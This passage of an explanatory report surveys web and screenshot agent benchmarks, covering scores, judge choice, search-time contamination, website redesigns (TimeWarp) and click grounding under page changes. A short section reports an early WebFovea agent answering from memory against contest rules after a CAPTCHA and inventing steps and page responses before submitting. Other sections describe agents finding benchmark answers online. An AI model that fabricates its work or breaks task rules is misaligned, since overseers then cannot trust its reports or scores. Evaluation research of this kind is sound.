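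Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen much further, according to developers. In March 2026, Browser Use, the company behind the scaffold, reported 97% for its cloud agent on all 300 tasks. It listed 86% for a system running Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% for Google's Gemini computer-use agent. The company used its own AI judge, which it describes as aligned with human graders.

Independent figures are older and much lower. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page on *SeeAct*, a scaffold from early 2024, lists 42.33% for GPT-5, the highest score on the page. The leaderboard has stopped adding new models, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page. The gap between 42% and 97% reflects newer models, different scaffolds and different judges, but how much each contributes is unknown.

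The choice of judge can change the score substantially. When Xue and colleagues graded the same Operator runs in three ways, the success rate was 61.3% with human judges, 71.8% with their automatic judge running on GPT-4o, and 58.3% with the same automatic judge running on o4-mini. Steel.dev warns about this on its *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the official leaderboard, asks developers to use o4-mini and not to train on the tasks. The tasks are public, though, so the group has to trust developers not to train on them.

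A newer test suggests that live websites are still difficult. WebRetriever has 1,550 tasks on 800 sites, and the best baseline on its leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's computer-use tools, completed 47%. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent running the older Claude Opus 4.6 that scored 57 out of 100 on a separate set of hidden contest tasks, up from 31 for its first version. The model stayed the same, and most of the improvement came from repairs to the software between the model and the browser. One bug had placed every click at three-quarters of its intended coordinates.

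That 26-point improvement is as large as Operator's drop in score from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web. A difference between scores from different scaffolds is therefore weak evidence of memorization. None of these tables includes the strongest agents of late 2026.

### Answers from memory and from the web

Some test questions do not require a web agent. Akkil and colleagues judged that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks ask for well-known facts or things a simple search would find, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres. They estimated this by reading the tasks and did not measure how many a model could answer without a browser.

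These tasks inflate a high score only slightly. If an agent with an overall score of 87% solved all of them, it would still score about 85% on the rest. The effect is larger for a weak agent. If one with an overall score of 40% also solved all of them, it would score 29% on the rest.

Agents may also fall back on memory when a website blocks them. Han reports that an early version of WebFovea answered from memory after it encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. In another task, the model invented a series of steps and page responses in one reply, then submitted an answer at step 1. The contest's rules required agents to find the answer on the named site and prohibited stored answers and search engines. Han does not report how often the agent answered from memory.

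An agent with access to the open web can also find the benchmark's answers during the test, which researchers call search-time contamination. The agent finds a copy of the test question with its solution, perhaps in a public dataset or on an exam preparation website, whereas the crude Google agent looked for the requested fact on an ordinary page.

Kapoor and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, used an AI tool to search 1,634 run records for signs of shortcuts. The records came from AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, and two other benchmarks. In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent had found the official answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. The team also excluded the results of an agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, because its developers had put real test examples in its prompt.

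Wang and colleagues measured search-time contamination on six sets of medical and scientific questions. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes answers but does not operate websites for a user. An AI judge checked whether each page it opened gave away the answer. From their counts, the share of questions with an exposed answer was:

| Question set | Questions | Answer exposed |
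|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, selected questions | 149 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% |

Older question sets had more leaks, probably because more websites have copied them. The leak rate also depends on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, compared with 3% for Tongyi on the full set.

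A score may be only slightly inflated even when many questions leak, because the inflation is roughly the share of questions with a leak multiplied by the difference the leak makes to accuracy. On MedMCQA, Tongyi was right on 97.5% of questions when it found the answer, and on 84.4% when it came across benchmark-related web addresses but neither the question text nor the answer. Leaks occurred on 24% of questions, so they inflated the score by about 3 points, assuming the two groups of questions were equally difficult. Wang and colleagues put the largest effect in their study at up to 4%.

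These rates may not apply to agents that operate websites. A question about a public fact is easy to copy onto another page, while a task such as adding an item to a cart requires the agent to change something on the site. Reading the solution elsewhere might help, but the agent would still have to carry out the steps.

### The effect of site familiarity alone

None of these studies isolates how much familiarity with a website adds to a score. To do that, a study would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar sites while keeping the tasks, grading and scaffold the same. It would also have to separate knowledge of the site from general skill at using the web.

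The closest figures are rough upper limits for particular agents. The single-attempt score of OpAgent's single model rose 8.1 points after practice on the test tasks and websites. If the practice did not also lower the score in other ways, site familiarity added at most 8.1 points, and some of the gain probably came from better general skill. The gain excludes any benefit from what the base model already knew about WebArena, whose sites and tasks have been public since 2023.

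Operator's remaining 7-point difference between the two live benchmarks is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not said which websites it used for training. Any advantage on familiar sites could be zero, or it could be larger than 7 points if easier tasks on Online-Mind2Web partly offset it.

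## What happens to a trained agent when a familiar website is redesigned?

If a company redesigns its website but keeps the content, an agent's tasks and their correct answers stay the same. Any change in its success rate then comes from the new design or from chance. Ishmam and Marino built TimeWarp to measure the effect of redesigns under controlled conditions. The small agents they trained on one design generally did better on that design than agents trained on a different one, by an average of 4 to 10 points depending on the model. Training on five designs worked better than training on one, even on a sixth design not used in training.

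### Three websites in six designs

TimeWarp has an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with articles from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from WebShop. The researchers modelled most of the designs on archived pages from real websites:

| Version | Wiki | News | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia, 2001 | BBC News, 1998–2001 | Amazon, 1999–2004 |
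| 2 | Wikipedia, 2002–03 | BBC News, 2002–07 | Amazon, 2005–11 |
| 3 | Wikipedia, 2003–04 | BBC News, 2008–15 | Amazon, 2012–14 |
| 4 | Wikipedia, 2005–22 | BBC News, 2016–22 | Amazon, 2015–25 |
| 5 | Wikipedia, 2023–25 | BBC News, 2023–25 | Temu, 2025 |
| 6 | minimal design | minimal design | original WebShop |

The designs differ in how they work as well as how they look. Version 1 of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page, accepts only exact titles and gives long articles no table of contents. Version 5 of the news site hides the search box until the agent clicks an icon. The shop puts product details on separate pages in versions 1 to 3 and in tabs in versions 4 and 5. Version 5 of the shop also has pop-up advertisements.

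Some sites change much more than others. The average shop page has 35 links, buttons and other interactive elements in version 5 and 4 in version 6, while the average encyclopedia page has between 329 and 398 in every version. Version 5 of the shop also imitates a different company, so going from version 4 to version 5 is more like visiting a new shop than seeing a redesign.

### The goals and the checker

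People wrote all 231 goals without templates, so a test goal is not just a training goal with a new product name. One goal is to count the sound bars that cost less than $150. Another is to start at the "Technology" article and keep following the first link until it leads to a page that does not exist. Some goals involve more than one site. Each of the 128 training goals and 103 test goals works on all six versions.

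The checker compares the agent's final message with a stored answer, using fixed rules for text, numbers and lists. Only two goals need a language model as judge. For purchases, the agent has to report a confirmation code that the shop generates from the product and chosen option.

A redesign can reveal that an agent relies on old addresses, element numbers, positions or sequences of steps. It would not reveal that an agent had memorized the stored answers, since those are the same in every version, but such memorization is unlikely to matter here because the test goals are new.

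People completed 100 of the 103 test goals (97.1%) on every version. This baseline is less thorough than it looks, because participants first tried each goal on one randomly chosen version, then retried only the failed and harder goals on all six. It still shows that nearly all the goals are achievable whatever the design.

### How one plan produces recordings for six designs

Ishmam and Marino had people correct written plans instead of recording tasks, because a plan, unlike a recording, still works after a website is redesigned. In one of their examples, the task is to find out whether the Biology article, the Physics article or both mention biophysics. The plan, which works wherever the search box is on the page, is to type "Biology" in the box, check the related pages, do the same for "Physics" and report the result.

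They collected their training data in four steps:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 drafted a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person corrected the plan and added checkpoints while looking at only one version of the site.
3. GPT-5 followed the plan on all six versions. At each step, it wrote down a thought, an updated plan, a note to remember and an action.
4. The checker discarded the runs that failed.

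GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of 768 runs with human-corrected plans, but in only 60% to 70% of runs in a small trial without the corrections. On a sample of 20 goals, a person took 27 seconds per goal to correct a plan and nearly two minutes to record the task by hand. The recording would also have to be repeated for every redesign.

One possible weakness is that the plans contain the answer. The biophysics plan ends with an instruction to reply "Biology", so GPT-5 can reach the right conclusion without working it out. A smaller model trained on its output might then learn to state conclusions it has not checked.

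### Results on familiar and unfamiliar designs

The agents in the table below read the page as an accessibility tree and learned from GPT-5's full responses, including its thoughts, plans and notes. The figures are success rates in percent, and bold marks designs in the agent's training data.

| Model | Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
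| | version 1 | **23.0** | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| | version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | **20.1** | 17.8 |
| | versions 1–5 | **31.7** | **30.4** | **31.7** | **31.3** | **31.0** | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | nothing | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 24.9 | 29.5 |
| | version 1 | **14.6** | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| | version 5 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 12.9 | 15.2 | **18.4** | 15.9 |
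| | versions 1–5 | **33.0** | **30.7** | **35.6** | **28.5** | **32.7** | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | version 1 | **18.1** | 15.9 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| | version 5 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.5 | **14.6** | 16.5 |
| | versions 1–5 | **29.1** | **27.9** | **25.6** | **25.2** | **24.3** | 26.2 |

Qwen-3 4B's scores follow the pattern that site-specific memorization would produce. After training on version 1, the model scored 23.0% on that version but only 9.7% on version 5, where the untrained model scored 18.8%. Training changed its scores on versions 1 through 6 by +1.0, +0.7, −2.9, −5.5, −9.1 and −10.1 points, respectively. Ishmam and Marino conclude that the more the design changes, the more agents fail.

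The other two models fit that conclusion less well. Llama-3.1 8B could barely complete a task before training, so training on any version improved its performance on all of them. Much of that gain probably came from learning basic browser use. After training on version 1, it did almost as well on version 4 as on version 1, despite the many changes between them.

The thinking model got worse on every version, whichever single design it trained on. Ishmam and Marino suggest that GPT-5's way of reasoning did not suit the model, or that training with a shorter context than it originally had did some harm. But the size of the drop still depended somewhat on the design. After training on version 5, the model's score fell by 6.5 points on version 5 and by 13.6 to 16.5 points on each of the others.

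### Does an agent do best on its own design?

Training can teach an agent about one design, but it can also improve or damage the model in general. Comparing a trained agent with its base model doesn't separate these effects. It is better to compare the agent trained on version 1 with the agent trained on version 5. They share a base model, training goals and method, and were trained on about the same number of recordings, so the general effects of training should be similar for both.

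| Model | Advantage of the version 1 agent on version 1 | Advantage of the version 5 agent on version 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 9.4 points | 10.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 7.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | −0.3 points | 8.7 points | 4.2 points |

With only 103 test goals, some of these differences could be due to chance. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent goals is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.9 points for a score of 20%. The researchers averaged three runs, and counting each run as a separate goal would lower the standard error to 2.3 points. Their published errors for one agent match this second calculation. But three attempts at one goal provide less information about an agent's general ability than attempts at three different goals, so the true standard error is probably between the two.

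With the more cautious calculation, the standard errors of the three averages are about 3.6, 3.3 and 3.4 points. Qwen-3 4B's advantage is therefore 2.7 standard errors, Llama's is 1.8 and the thinking model's is 1.2. The first is unlikely to be due to chance, while the other two are in the same direction but aren't convincing on their own. If all three runs used the same trained model, the standard errors also leave out the variation from repeating the training.

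The comparison that looks most dramatic, Qwen-3 4B's drop from 18.8% to 9.7% on version 5, is weaker evidence, at 1.9 standard errors by the same calculation. The model's 1-point gain on version 1 is indistinguishable from zero.

Even a real advantage could come from habits that suit old websites in general, because all three sites change eras together. TimeWarp has no unfamiliar website from 2001 to test for this, and Ishmam and Marino do not count actions that would have worked only on the old design.

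### Little sign of memory after plain cloning

When Ishmam and Marino trained all three models on bare actions from version 6, the models mostly performed poorly on every version, even though this kind of training should in theory encourage memorization most. Qwen-3 4B scored 18.1% on version 6, below its untrained score of 23.0%, and did better on versions 2, 3 and 4. The other two models did best on version 6, but narrowly. Llama scored 6.5% there and at most 4.5% elsewhere, and the thinking model scored 11.0% there and 10.7% on version 4.

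An agent that has memorized a design should do well on it, so these scores are poor evidence of memorization. They don't rule it out, though, because training may have damaged other abilities the tasks require. There were also large differences between sites that the overall averages don't show. Across the six versions, Qwen-3 4B's score rose from 25.3% to 38.9% on news goals and fell from 20.3% to 11.5% on encyclopedia goals.

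The news site provides the best hint of a memorized procedure. Averaged over the three models, the agents cloned from version 6 solved over 20% of the news goals on most versions but only about 5% on version 5, where they had to click an icon before they could search. An agent that had learned to start by typing in the search box would fail this way. However, agents in general often make errors with the icon, so the drop may have little to do with training.

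### Five designs, or five times as much data?

After training on versions 1 to 5, Qwen-3 4B scored 29.7% on version 6, far above the 12.9% and 17.8% it scored there after training on one design. Its score was also 6.7 points above the untrained model's, but that gap is only about one standard error. The thinking model scored 27.9%, slightly below its untrained score.

Having seen a design still seemed to help. Qwen-3 4B gained an average of 11.4 points over the untrained model on the five designs in its training data, compared with 6.7 on the unseen one. The thinking model gained 3.5 points on the familiar designs and lost 1.6 on the unseen one. Llama's gains were nearly identical, at 25.7 points on the familiar designs and 25.4 on the unseen one.

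Training on five designs instead of one also means up to 640 recordings instead of 128, and about five times as many training updates. An experiment in the appendices varies the amount of data, but it does not show how much the variety of designs helps on its own. It compares cloning bare actions from version 6 with training on full responses from all six versions. The first method stops improving as the data grows and the second keeps improving, but Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that the two differ in both the number of designs and the content of the recordings.

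The researchers could easily run a proper control by taking one recording of each training goal from a randomly chosen design, which would give 128 recordings spread over five designs. If an agent trained on these did better on version 6 than an agent trained on 128 recordings of one design, the variety of designs would be the likely reason.

Version 6 is also a fairly easy test. It has the plainest pages, and the untrained Qwen-3 4B already did best there. Its shop uses the original WebShop interface, which has been public since 2022, so the base models may have seen it. Holding out version 5, with its hidden search box and pop-ups, would be a harder test.

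Ishmam and Marino also measured consistency as the share of goals that Qwen-3 4B solved on at least one version but failed on another. Training on all six versions lowered this share from 75% to 64%. They take such a mismatch as a sign that the design caused the failure, but it can also happen by chance. An agent with a 20% chance of solving any goal, whatever the design, would show a mismatch on 74% of goals after one attempt per version (1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶). At the trained agent's success rate of 38%, the expected share rises to 94%. The untrained model's 75% is therefore no evidence that redesigns cause its failures, while the trained agent's 64% shows more consistency than chance would produce.

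### Training on the new design afterwards

When a website changes, an agent's owner might retrain the agent on the new version. Ishmam and Marino tried this in reverse, training Qwen-3 4B and Llama on version 6 and then on version 1. Both models then did worse on version 6 than they had before the second round of training.

The researchers suggest that this could be catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Forgetting may not be the whole explanation, because Qwen-3 4B scored 10 points below its base model on version 6 after training on version 1 alone, when it had learned nothing about version 6 to forget.

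Similar declines occur outside TimeWarp. *CGL* (2026) describes agents that lose much of their performance on earlier apps as they train on new ones. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, found that existing training methods could not keep agents accurate at locating screen elements as software types and screen resolutions changed.

Training on recordings from other websites didn't help either. Agents that trained on WebArena-Lite before TimeWarp did worse on version 6 than agents that trained only on TimeWarp. In the other direction, training on full responses from TimeWarp gave better results on WebArena-Lite than plain cloning did.

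### Untrained visual agents also struggle with redesigns

Ishmam and Marino tested three models that can read either text or screenshots, without training any of them on the sites. When Qwen-3 VL 8B read HTML, its success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across the six versions. With numbered marks on a screenshot, it ranged from 2.6% on version 1 to 21.4% on version 4. With plain screenshots, it averaged 0.6%.

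The researchers' explanation is that a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its underlying text. Scrolling may also matter, because a search box at the bottom of a long page can be missing from the first screenshot. Some visual agents never found the box and got stuck clicking on things that were not buttons or links.

The difference between text and images depends on the model. Gemma-3 12B's scores varied by about 7 points across versions with either HTML or numbered marks. But Qwen-3 VL's varied by nearly 19 points, so a redesign can matter a lot even to an agent that was never trained on the site.

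### Changing the controls, the tools or the rules

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of the actions available to an agent, using synonyms in one variant and meaningless symbols in the other. They described what each renamed action did.

The largest effect was on the WebShop score of AgentLM-14B, a 2023 agent trained on recordings from the same set of benchmarks. Its score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 on one variant and 3.1 on the other. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, improved slightly on both. But the newer GPT-5-mini, which also had no such training, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on one of them, so a collapse after renaming doesn't always come from training on recordings.

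Gu and colleagues also tested recent open models before and after training them. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5% to 55% with the original action names. With the new names, the trained model scored 44% and 36%, below the untrained model's 49% and 45%. On WebShop, the trained Qwen3 and Gemma3 models also scored lower after the renaming but often still beat their untrained versions, so they had learned some things that did not depend on the names.

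In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) tested agents that ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o and stored past experience outside the model. After the agents had built up memories of WebShop, Yin and Du altered the site, and success rates fell from 80–85% to 0–20%. An agent with no stored memories scored only 5% and 0% on the two altered versions. The stored memories had mostly become useless, but there is little sign that they made the agents worse than having none. When the agents checked their memories against the current site, success rates recovered to 85–95%, although each figure comes from only twenty rounds.

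Real software updates can make tasks easier. *SKILL.nb* (2026) reports that agents starting fresh did better on newer versions of GitLab than on version 15, while agents reusing memories from version 15 often relied on outdated details. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) also found that stored skills failed more often after a site changed.

Evidence on stronger models is indirect. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on 200 linked versions of an online shop. The agents called software tools instead of using a browser, and had no special training on the shop. When some of the tools were removed, GPT-5's score fell from 0.56 to 0.45 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.49 to 0.37, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose slightly. Each version had newly generated tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of these changes.

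After the removal, GPT-5's average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. GPT-5 had not been fine-tuned on the shop, so repeated attempts at an outdated action do not prove memorization.

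## Do agents that work from screenshots remember where buttons were?

An agent that works from screenshots has to give a position for every click, so it might plausibly memorize positions. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, altered archived web pages and checked whether three 7-billion-parameter models still clicked the right element. Shrinking the page lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points, while shuffling and restyling the buttons made little difference. The models may remember some positions, but other explanations fit most of the results at least as well.

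### From an instruction to a point

Grounding is the step where a model turns an instruction such as "click the Submit button" into a place on the screen. *GoClick* (2026), which presents a small model for this step, defines it as c = g(I, L; φ), where I is the screenshot, L is the description of the element, φ is the model's weights, and c is a box around the element or the point at its centre. The description can refer to position ("the button at the top right"), appearance ("the blue submit button") or function ("the login field").

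Models usually write the point to click as text, which they learn from screenshots paired with descriptions of on-screen elements and their correct coordinates. *UI-TARS* (2025) describes an agent whose grounding data included about 18 million elements from public datasets. The agent's coordinates are relative to the size of the screen.

A model that uses relative coordinates can still recognise a shop and recall where its search box was. The remembered position still works at a different resolution if the page keeps its proportions, but zooming out can make it wrong by moving elements within the window. Standard grounding tests use each screenshot once with one instruction, so they can't show whether a model located an element from the screenshot's contents or from a memorised position.

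### Four versions of each page

Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from Mind2Web, whose archived pages include the code and can therefore be edited and displayed again. They made four versions of each page:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Original | none |
| Style | a random visual theme and a shuffled order of buttons |
| Precision | 70% browser zoom |
| Text shrink | text at 80% of its original size, with a minimum of 11 pixels |

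Each version came with a direct instruction that named the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one that described it by its neighbour, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". The models answered with and without written reasoning, and a click counted as a hit if it fell inside the target's box. Each test was a single click, so a bad plan or an earlier mistake couldn't cause a miss.

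All three models have the same ancestor. Qwen2.5VL-7B is the base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds a large amount of supervised training on screens, and GTA1-7B adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the right element. These are the hit rates on the original pages, with the change in points for each altered version:

| Model | Instruction | Original | 70% zoom | Shuffled and restyled | Smaller text |
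|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | direct | 86.9% | −3.3 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| | relational | 45.0% | −4.9 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | direct | 91.0% | −6.2 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| | relational | 35.0% | −5.4 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| GTA1-7B | direct | 92.8% | −3.6 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| | relational | 65.8% | −7.9 | +0.3 | −1.8 |

There were 12 comparisons for each change, counting runs with and without reasoning separately. The loss was statistically significant in nine of them for zoom, one for shuffling and restyling, and none for smaller text. One significant result in 12 is about what chance would produce.

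### Why did zooming out hurt?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models encode absolute positions at a fixed scale, which zooming disrupts. But zooming to 70% also roughly halves the area of every target (0.7² = 0.49), so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. It also makes text harder to read, shrinking 14-pixel text to just under 10 pixels. The text-shrink version never produces text that small, so the models' good results on it don't rule out legibility as a cause.

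Converting a position in an image into coordinates is also error-prone in itself. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) describes this conversion as unstable and reports that adding explicit reference coordinates helped, especially on displays with higher resolutions than those in training.

Most of the weakness to zooming was already present in the base model, Qwen2.5VL-7B. Before any of the later training on screens, it lost 3.3 and 4.9 points from zooming on the two kinds of instruction. The other two models lost at most 3 points more than it did on either kind, and with 390 steps a gap of that size could easily be chance. The base model had seen some agent data of its own, though, so it isn't a completely clean baseline.

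Shuffling the buttons tests layout memory more directly, and the average loss across all three models was only 1.2 points. A model that chose buttons by their place in the order would mostly fail this test, so the small loss is evidence against a strong version of the claim.

The shuffling may have been milder than it sounds. Wang and colleagues don't report how many targets moved, or how far. They also discarded a step if any of its four versions looked extremely unrealistic or had an ambiguous target, which may have removed some of the most disruptive changes.

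### Answers change even when the average doesn't

The flip rate is the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the page changes. If ten answers in a hundred get worse and ten get better, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 20%. Across all three models, with 4,680 pairs of answers per change, the counts were:

| Change | Flip rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
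|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 15.5% | 485 | 241 |
| Shuffled and restyled | 14.9% | 378 | 320 |
| Smaller text | 10.7% | 267 | 233 |

Shuffling and restyling changed almost as many answers as zooming did, but the gains nearly cancelled the losses. The net loss of 58 answers would be 2.2 standard errors if the answers were independent, but they aren't, because the same 390 steps appear 12 times. There may be a small real loss, but the data don't establish one.

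A high flip rate is not a sign of memory, because some answers might change even if the model saw the same screenshot twice. Wang and colleagues don't report a flip rate for that case. They do report two average accuracies for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5 on the original pages, 63.0% and 63.3%, so repeated runs are probably not identical.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MVP*, found similar instability after a much smaller change, adding a 28-pixel border to screenshots of professional software. With the border, about 7.3% of GTA1-7B's answers went from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right. The predicted points moved by an average of 193 pixels, whereas a model repeating a remembered position would have clicked in nearly the same place. The instability was worse for small targets, which is another reason to expect trouble at 70% zoom.

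To fix this, they showed the model several enlarged crops of the screenshot and took the centre of the largest cluster of answers. This raised GTA1-7B's accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7% and the larger Qwen3VL-32B's from 55.3% to 74.0%. Cropping changes where everything is in the image, so it should hurt a model that relies mainly on remembered positions, although the larger targets could make up for some of that.

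### Clicks where the target used to be

The best evidence for memory is that, after zooming, the models sometimes clicked an element where the target had been at the original scale. Wang and colleagues report this but not how often it happened. The frequency matters because some misses will land there by accident, particularly on a crowded page. It would help to compare it with how often the same model clicks that spot on the zoomed page when it has a different target.

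Wang and colleagues' published example of a zoom failure, in a blog post, shows UI-TARS-1.5 looking for the "View Deal" button for a particular flight. The model found the button on the original page, but at 70% zoom it clicked a fake "View Deal" button in an advertisement. This is a different kind of error from clicking where a button used to be, because a model can confuse two buttons with the same label without remembering where either of them was.

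The paper also describes models that mistake the formula bar in Google Sheets for a browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. This is a positional habit, but it concerns software in general rather than one website. The paper also cites *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) as support, but that study measures how changes in items' appearance affect which ones agents prefer to click, which is a different question.

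#### Had the models seen these pages?

At least one of the models may remember button positions from its training data. The UI-TARS paper lists MM-Mind2Web, a version of Mind2Web with screenshots, among its training data. That paper covers the first UI-TARS, and the training recipe for version 1.5 is not public. GTA1-7B started from UI-TARS-1.5, so it would have inherited any exposure to that data. Qwen2.5VL's training data included unspecified recordings of agents.

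Even in the first UI-TARS, Mind2Web was a small part of the training data. All the public web recordings came to about 6,400, compared with 145,000 from phones. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their 390 steps come from the part of Mind2Web that developers normally use for training. They also didn't compare familiar websites with unfamiliar ones, so even proof that the models rely on position would not show that they remembered these particular sites.

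### "The button above X"

The largest drops in hit rate in the study came from changing the instruction. On the original pages, switching from direct to relational instructions lowered the rate by 27 points for GTA1-7B, 42 for Qwen2.5VL-7B and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

These drops are weak evidence about whether the model remembers layouts, because the screenshot and the target's position stayed the same. The new instruction leaves out the target's name, so the model has to find a neighbouring element and work out what is above or beside it. Weak spatial reasoning is the simpler explanation. In one case, UI-TARS-1.5 had to click the link to the left of "Side effects". It named the correct link in its reasoning but clicked one on the right.

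Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 points to 49, so some of the information it needed was available in the image. But GTA1-7B did worse with reasoning on both kinds of instruction, which may be because it was trained with reinforcement learning or because it was trained to output only coordinates.

Fine-tuning seemed to narrow what UI-TARS-1.5 could do. It beat its base model by 4 points on direct instructions but trailed it by 10 on relational ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised training caused the loss and that reinforcement learning reversed it, since GTA1-7B reached 65.8%. But the training stages also used different data, so the comparison can't establish whether the training method or the data caused these changes.

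### Training on altered pages

In robotics, developers often vary the colours, textures and lighting of a simulator so that a robot doesn't learn to depend on them. This is called domain randomization. Developers can do the equivalent for web agents by training them on randomly altered pages, which in principle encourages an agent to recognise an element rather than recall its position.

Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They generated new examples from Mind2Web's training set and used a 30-billion-parameter model to filter out bad ones. They then fine-tuned UI-TARS with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. At rank 8, the setting they chose, the added weights came to about 3 million, or 0.042% of the model's parameters.

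| Training examples | Average hit rate, original pages | Loss from zoom, direct | Loss from zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 restyled | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500 zoomed or with smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500 with all the changes | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 with all the changes, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 with all the changes, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
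| 25,000 ordinary screenshots | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

None of the training noticeably improved how the model handled zoom. The smaller runs barely changed average accuracy, and the longest run lowered it by about 2 points. On ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding test, scaling up to 25,000 examples lowered accuracy on desktop screens by about 6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting and to the model fitting quirks of the altered pages.

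This is a poor test of domain randomization as a whole. Restyling had lowered the model's score by only 1 to 3 points, so training on restyled pages had little to fix. Zoom was the larger problem, but only one in eight of the 25,000 examples was zoomed. The researchers also tried only one base model, one loss and one LoRA setting. They claim only that this common, inexpensive recipe didn't solve the problem, not that training can't. TimeWarp's text agents did improve after training on five designs, though they also had more data.

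### Larger and newer models

A program can pass some popular tests by clicking fixed positions. For *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) wrote a script that repeats recorded clicks and keystrokes without using any input from the screen. It scored 71.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that made the recordings, scored 70.6%.

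The script can succeed more often than the model it was recorded from because it replays one successful run saved from several attempts. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83%.

D'Oro and colleagues then used DigiWorld, their own set of 15 phone apps, in which the data, theme and starting screen vary. The script scored 6.9% there and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%. The script succeeded mostly on simple tasks, such as logging out, where the button stays in one place. Claude must therefore have used the screen for many of the DigiWorld tasks. We can't conclude the same about OSWorld from its score there alone, although the experiment gave no evidence that Claude had memorized OSWorld.

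DigiWorld also shows that a model's success rate can vary even when it has no memory of an app. Changing one feature at a time shifted the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 9 to 21 points, depending on the model and the feature. The researchers built the apps for the benchmark, so the models had no earlier version to remember. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with purpose-built apps. The average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63% on the same simple tasks, depending on the version of the apps.

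General layout habits may explain some failures. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) reports that, of the changes it tested, switching from a phone to a tablet layout reduced performance the most, with many open agents falling to nearly zero. It attributes this to the agents' dependence on vertical phone screens.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *RealGUINoise*. They tested agents with pop-ups, delays and other disturbances, most of which have little to do with remembered positions. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026) still describes lasting differences between users' screens as underexplored. None of these studies covers the strongest agents of late 2026 or counts how often a model clicks a target's old position.

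## Is knowledge of one website worth having, and does it survive an update?

If a company's agent operates one internal system, knowing that system is an advantage, and a test on the same system measures what the company needs. It is less clear how much of the advantage survives an update. In SkillShift-Bench, a benchmark designed to measure this, agents with stored skills did 6 to 17 points worse on a changed version of the software, but outdated skills probably explain only part of the drop.

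### An agent for one system

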